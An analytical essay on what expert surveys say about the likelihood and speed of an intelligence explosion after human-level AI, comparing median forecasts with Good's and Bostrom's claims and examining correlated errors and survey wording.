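Respondents also gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already carry out major parts of AI research on their own, and that they have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The forecast date looks too late, but we can't judge it yet because none of this evidence shows a system choosing a question, doing the research and writing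 a high-quality paper without help.

| Forecast | When the forecasters made it | Forecast date | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Late 2025 | End of 2030 | Reached soon after the survey |
| Theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Probably reached, not verified |
| High-quality machine learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Parts of the work only |

All the visible errors are in the same direction, with AI improving faster than the experts expected. This is partly because little time has passed. Three years after a survey, a twenty-two-year forecast can only have been proved wrong by AI succeeding early. A forecast that robots will install the wiring in new houses by 2040 may be far too optimistic, but nobody will know until 2040. The visible errors also concern mathematics and software, where AI has done especially well. And a 50% date allows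 for an even chance of earlier success, so judging the experts' accuracy fairly requires many more than these three forecasts.

Some early forecasts may have erred in the other direction. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, later respondents gave later dates, which suggests that they found the original forecasts too optimistic. But this only compares one set of guesses with another. AI Impacts kept every old task on the list even if AI could already do it, and respondents could only answer with a time in the future. Some dates may have moved later because respondents hadn't noticed that AI could already do the task.

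This record gives a weak reason to suspect that the two-year medians on the explosion questions are too low. Researchers who underestimate how quickly AI improves at programming could also underestimate how quickly it would improve after HLMI. But they could still be right that factories, experiments and regulation would slow progress once programming was no longer the obstacle.

### A vote share that became a probability

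"Rapid AI progress" has no official measure, so LEAP asked panellists to predict how their own panel would vote on it in 2030. The average expert predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the vote, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Readers objected on two grounds. The scenario that matches best may still match poorly, so choosing it doesn't mean that everything in it has happened. More seriously, a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, because a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report.

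An invented example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Each of these forecasters would give the same answer to LEAP's question:

| What the forecaster expects | Predicted vote share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| The panel will certainly be divided, with 23% for "rapid" and more for "moderate" | 23% | 0% |
| The panel will be unanimous, with a 23% chance that it chooses "rapid" | 23% | 23% |
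| An even chance that 46% choose "rapid" and the rest split equally; otherwise nobody chooses it | 23% | 50% |

Nobody can work out the probability from the answer alone. The original wording could have overstated or understated experts' belief in rapid progress, and the correction isn't enough to tell which.

### How many independent opinions there are

A large sample averages out errors only if people make different ones, and AI researchers may share many of theirs. Few of them study takeoffs, so those with an opinion may have taken it from the same handful of books, essays and news stories. The question about the explosion argument also includes the argument itself, in a version that goes back to Good, so respondents who rate it highly may only mean that it seemed plausible on first reading.

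Statisticians have a formula for the cost of shared mistakes. If n people answer, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 299 respondents are worth | 2,778 respondents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

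If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, surveying nine times as many people barely makes the estimate more accurate. The formula applies to means, but shared errors affect medians in much the same way. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, so the table shows only that modest shared error would cancel the benefit of a large sample.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' extinction question. According to the paper, these are not independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. The models are an extreme case, but researchers can read the same polls. The invitation to the 2023 survey linked to the results of the two earlier rounds, and the 2016 results had been among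 the most widely discussed research of 2017.

There is also some evidence that respondents don't simply copy one another. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although their dates varied enormously. Many respondents evidently don't know what their colleagues think, so they would find it hard to copy them. But people who disagree widely can still share a mistake. If everyone underestimates how much a shortage of chips would slow automated research, their answers can be too high on average even if they cover the whole scale.

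Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues find this significant because they regard the methods as independent. The methods are only partly independent, since the people behind them all watched the same AI systems appear and read one another's forecasts. The medians for an intelligence explosion have even less independent support. Respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 came from the same field, read the same question wording and had never seen HLMI, so three medians of 10% are much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

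## Whether the low probabilities contradict Good and Bostrom

The medians can contradict Good or Bostrom only where a survey question and an author's claim cover the same period. Good set no deadline for an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts asked about the first two years and the first thirty years after HLMI.

### One time scale

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts days at most. The two-year question covers all of these takeoffs and the quickest of those he calls moderate. The thirty-year question covers all the moderate takeoffs and the quickest slow ones. Neither question covers a takeoff that lasts a century.

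| Claim | Time it allows | Closest survey answer | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (Bostrom) | Days at most | Vastly better machines within two years | At most 10% |
| Fast or moderate takeoff (Bostrom) | Up to some years | None, but it lies between the two-year and thirty-year answers | Between 10% and 60% |
| Superintelligence soon after AI+ (Chalmers) | Decades | Vastly better machines within thirty years | 60% |
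| Intelligence explosion (Good) | No limit | The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% |

The 10% median counts against a takeoff in hours or days, but it doesn't contradict Good, whose argument would still hold if the explosion took fifty years to come. Researchers disagree with Good about how certain an explosion is. He wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow, but only 9% of respondents in 2023 gave the argument more than an 80% chance of being broadly correct. Some of the other 91% may still accept what Good wrote in 1965, because the survey's version of the argument adds a tenfold speed-up and a five-year limit.

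Bostrom is harder to place. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and the border between moderate and slow falls somewhere between the survey's two dates. Estimating a probability for a date in between requires an assumption. The simplest is that, from year 2 to year 30, the event has the same chance of happening in every year that begins without it. The chance that it has happened by year t is then

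P(t) = 1 − (1 − P₂) × [(1 − P₃₀) / (1 − P₂)]^((t − 2)/28)

where P₂ and P₃₀ are the survey answers for two and thirty years.

For machines vastly better than people, this gives 29% by year 10 and 47% by year 20. Bostrom's claim was about takeoffs that do happen, so it is fairer to divide these figures by the 60% for thirty years. If a moderate takeoff can last up to ten years, the chance that a takeoff completed within thirty years is fast or moderate is about 48%, and the median respondent disagrees slightly with Bostrom. The chance rises to about 78%, and the median respondent agrees with him, if a moderate takeoff can last up to twenty years. Counting takeoffs longer than thirty years would lower both figures. Bostrom never specified the maximum length of a moderate takeoff precisely enough to decide between the two cases. His takeoff also probably covers a larger gain in ability than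 the survey's, so the same respondents might consider it less likely within any given period.

### The chance of a speed-up within five years

The explosion argument has a limit of five years, but AI Impacts asked about faster technological progress only for two and thirty years. The same formula can fill the gap. With medians of 20% and 80%, the chance that no speed-up has happened falls from 0.80 to 0.20 over 28 years. That is a fall of about 4.8% a year, since 0.25^(1/28) = 0.952. By year 5 the chance of a speed-up is

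1 − 0.80 × 0.952³ = 31%

This is ten percentage points below the bottom of the 41–60% band that the median respondent chose for the argument. The size of the gap depends on assuming a constant yearly chance, but the two-year median implies a higher chance at the start, about 10.6% a year, because 0.894² = 0.80.

| What happens between year 2 and year 5 | Chance of a speed-up by year 5 |
|---|---|
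| No speed-up begins | 20% |
| The yearly chance is constant from year 2 to year 30 | 31% |
| The yearly chance stays as high as in the first two years | 43% |

The last row falls inside the band, so the medians for technology don't strictly conflict with the median for the argument, although the most natural estimate is lower. The technology medians also imply that a speed-up is about twice as likely in each of the first two years as in each later year. The same is roughly true of vastly better machines, with a chance of 5.1% a year in the first two years and 2.9% a year after that. A believer in Good's loop would expect this pattern, with the greatest chance just after machines take over.

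The wording can explain the rest of the gap. In AI Impacts' questionnaire, the argument is that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster, while the question about technology is how likely it is that progress "will" speed up. Suppose a researcher gives the argument a 50% chance of being right and thinks a speed-up within five years can happen only if it is right. For the overall chance to be 31%, the speed-up must have a 62% chance of happening if the argument is right, because 0.50 × 0.62 = 0.31. Most people would say that something "could" happen even if they thought it much less likely than that, so it is surprising that the gap isn't larger. Respondents may have read "could" as something close to "would", or they may expect technology to speed up for reasons other than a feedback loop.

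The argument's five-year period may also start later than HLMI, because it begins only when AI systems do nearly all research and development. If laboratories take a little over three years after HLMI to reach that point, the period ends a little over eight years after HLMI. By then the constant-chance estimate has reached 41%, the bottom of the band.

### Medians that don't fit together

Even without these differences, nobody should expect the medians to match exactly. In 2023 different people answered the different questions, and medians don't combine as the probabilities of a single person do. These three invented researchers all reason consistently, and all think a speed-up can happen only if the argument is correct:

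| Researcher | Chance that the argument is correct | Chance of a speed-up if it is | Overall chance of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Median | 50% | 80% | 16% |

Multiplying the medians in the middle columns suggests an overall chance of 40%, but the actual median is 16%. Two medians can therefore appear to contradict each other even when each person's answers are consistent.

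### Why the two-year answers are low

None of this explains why most researchers think machines that can outdo people at every task would probably need more than two years to far surpass them. The researchers may reject a premise of the argument, picture a different event, expect delays, or not have thought much about the question.

Many respondents evidently reject a premise, since 47% considered the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct. Some of the firmest sceptics never answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". But the median probability given for vastly better machines rises from 10% for two years to 60% for thirty, and a researcher who is sure the loop will fail has little reason to give a much higher answer for the longer period.

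Most respondents also had little reason, from their own careers, to think that AI research was running out of ideas. In the 2016 round, 67% told Grace and colleagues that machine learning had advanced faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said the first half. This is weak evidence about the loop, because a growing number of human researchers could have caused the acceleration.

The 80% median for faster technology within thirty years doesn't show that respondents accept the loop either. The question mentions machine intelligence but no feedback, and a large enough workforce of human-level machines could speed up research without improving itself. Respondents could therefore reject the loop and still give high answers about technology, but rejecting it doesn't account well for the steep rise in their answers about vastly better machines.

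Respondents may instead have pictured a different event from the one Bostrom describes. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI would be vastly better than people "zero (0) years after HLMI". He reasons that a machine built on completely different principles would not beat people at everything by only a small margin. On this view, it makes no sense to give AI only a 10% chance of being vastly better than people two years after HLMI.

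He is probably right about most tasks. HLMI arrives only when machines overtake people at the last task, and by then they may have been far ahead at others for years. But the survey question is about machines vastly better than people at all professions, including any they have only just mastered. A researcher who expects the last few skills to improve slowly can answer 10% without contradiction.

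Another possibility is that respondents expected the explosion to come before HLMI, once machines could do AI research but not yet manual jobs such as plumbing. Someone who expects a tenfold speed-up in 2040 and HLMI in 2045 might see no reason for a second dramatic increase after 2045. The surveys give little sign that many respondents thought this way. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. In 2016 the median estimates for automating the work of AI researchers were between 80 and 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied, compared with between 10 and 13 years for truck drivers. If machines take over research that late, the loop has little time to run before HLMI.

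The Cybernews poll is better evidence that people use the same words for different events. According to Playtech.ro, about 6% of respondents said that superintelligence already existed, compared with the 26% who said the same of recursive self-improvement. At least a fifth of respondents therefore believe that recursive self-improvement is happening but has not yet produced superintelligence. Those who think it is still years away presumably mean something much more powerful by the term.

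Expected delays fit the pattern of the survey answers best, because they lower the two-year figures but leave the thirty-year figures high. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* forecasts one such delay, the "diffusion gap", which is the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The post gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. For comparison, personal computers took about twenty years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them.

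The constant-chance estimate for faster technology gives similar numbers, 24% by year 3 and 46% by year 10. The resemblance is partly luck, because the events are different and the blog starts counting from a less capable machine. But the estimate shows that someone can take an explosion seriously and still give answers like the median respondent's. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether self-improvement would stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

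Slow adoption can't fully explain the low probabilities. It should delay global technological progress more than it delays the best machines, which exist in a laboratory before they are adopted. But the median probability within two years was 20% for technology and 10% for vastly better machines. Delays within research, such as long training runs, slow experiments and chip shortages, would affect both. The requirement that machines be vastly better at every profession could push the figure for machines lower.

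Mowshowitz suspects that respondents chose not to think very hard about what would follow HLMI. In the 2016 round, 33% said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would be developed, and only 8% said a great deal. Some of the answers also look careless. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI researchers to be automated in 109 years, but all occupations, which include AI research, in 104. Few people gave those two estimates, so a handful of odd answers could have caused the mismatch.

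Lack of study does not seem to explain the low two-year answers, because the participants from the AGI conferences also gave low ones, and they had probably discussed superintelligence more than most of the other people in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Their medians were 15% for two years and 90% for thirty, compared with 5% and 50% for the most-cited authors. Familiarity with the argument, or enthusiasm for it, seems to go with much greater confidence that machines will eventually pull far ahead.

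The 2023 results don't provide a better test, because Grace and colleagues didn't break down answers to the explosion questions by how much respondents had thought about the subject. Their tables for other questions also conflict. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, the same group's median answer is 5%, which is impossible if 71% answered above 10%. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post that reproduces the survey's results, AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so someone could make the missing comparison.

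Delays within research and the strict wording "all professions" together most plausibly explain the 10%. Outright rejection of the loop better explains why opinion on the argument itself is so divided.

### Two summaries of the same medians

Grace and colleagues called explosive progress "possible but improbable" after the 2016 round. After the 2023 round, they wrote that the median participant gave it "substantial credence", although the two-year medians were the same in both rounds.

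The case for "improbable" is that these medians are well below half even though the questions use loose phrases, "vastly cheaper" and "dramatically increase", that are easy to satisfy. Stricter wording would presumably lower the medians further. Extending the period to five years raises the estimate for technology only to about 31%.

One reason to call these probabilities substantial is that nothing similar has ever happened. Even the Industrial Revolution took decades, so a researcher who gives a 20% chance to a tenfold speed-up within two years is taking seriously a change without historical precedent. Decisions also often depend on much smaller probabilities. For example, an engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing within two years would close it.

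Both summaries are accurate. Respondents thought an intelligence explosion "improbable" in the first two years, but they took the possibility seriously enough to justify "substantial" as well. "Improbable" misleads only if a writer omits the two-year limit. Müller and Bostrom simplified in the opposite direction. They write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, which fits the overall median but not the view of the most-cited authors, who gave it an even chance.

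### When a poll should count against an argument

Surveys can help assess whether Good's premises are true, but not whether his conclusion follows from them. The conclusion doesn't follow from his first three steps, even if every AI researcher accepts it. If all the premises were true, including the one Good left unstated, the conclusion would be true even if most researchers rejected it. When a premise is disputed, AI researchers' opinions are relevant because researchers see how quickly good ideas run out and how long experiments take. Sarma and colleagues count this direct knowledge of technical progress as the main strength of expert surveys.

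That knowledge may be less useful for predicting an explosion than for predicting ordinary progress. In the paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues gave a reason to trust researchers' forecasts. Single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, and AI experts could use similar trends in their own field. An intelligence explosion would break those trends, so someone who forecasts by extending them would predict no explosion whether or not one was coming.

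Experts can also disagree widely about much more concrete events. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Mathematicians can check a proof, but nobody has tested researchers' judgement about what follows HLMI.

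How far a poll should change a reader's mind depends on how reliable the respondents are and how many independent opinions they represent. Suppose that a reader finds the explosion argument convincing enough to give it an 80% chance of being correct, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that each independent respondent judges such arguments correctly with probability a. Each opinion against the argument then multiplies the reader's odds by (1 − a)/a, and each opinion in favour cancels one against. In 2023, 47% of respondents leaned against the argument and 29% towards it, a difference of 18% of the sample. If the 299 answers are worth only ten independent opinions, as they would be with a correlation of 0.1 between errors, the surplus against the argument is 1.8 opinions:

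New odds = 4 × [(1 − a)/a]^1.8

| Chance that each respondent judges correctly | Reader's confidence if the sample is worth 10 opinions | Reader's confidence if all 299 are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 66% | Almost zero |
| 70% | 47% | Almost zero |

Only the split in opinion comes from the survey, and the other inputs are invented. The example shows how much the result depends on whether the respondents' judgements are independent. A reader who treats the 299 answers as 299 independent judgements, each slightly better than a coin toss, would have to abandon the argument. A reader who treats them as only ten independent judgements of the same quality should become less confident but still think the argument more likely right than wrong.

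Respondents' reasons would be more useful than their probabilities. AI Impacts presented the argument in a few sentences and asked for people's "current best guesses". It also provided an optional box for the considerations that had influenced their answers about an explosion. If one respondent described a bottleneck that no amount of machine labour could remove, readers could check the claim, and it could justifiably change their minds more than a hundred answers of "unlikely".

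The poll deserves the most weight on speed, where the arguments are weakest. Bostrom's equation gives no duration by itself, and his view that a slow takeoff was improbable was a judgement, as the survey answers are. His judgement followed a book-length analysis, so it should count for more than any one quick answer to a questionnaire. But the median probability of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was low in every group and every round. Anyone who expects a takeoff within days therefore needs a specific reason to think that researchers overestimate how long training runs, experiments and new chips will take. A forecast of ten or twenty years doesn't need the same defence, because it is consistent with the median answers.
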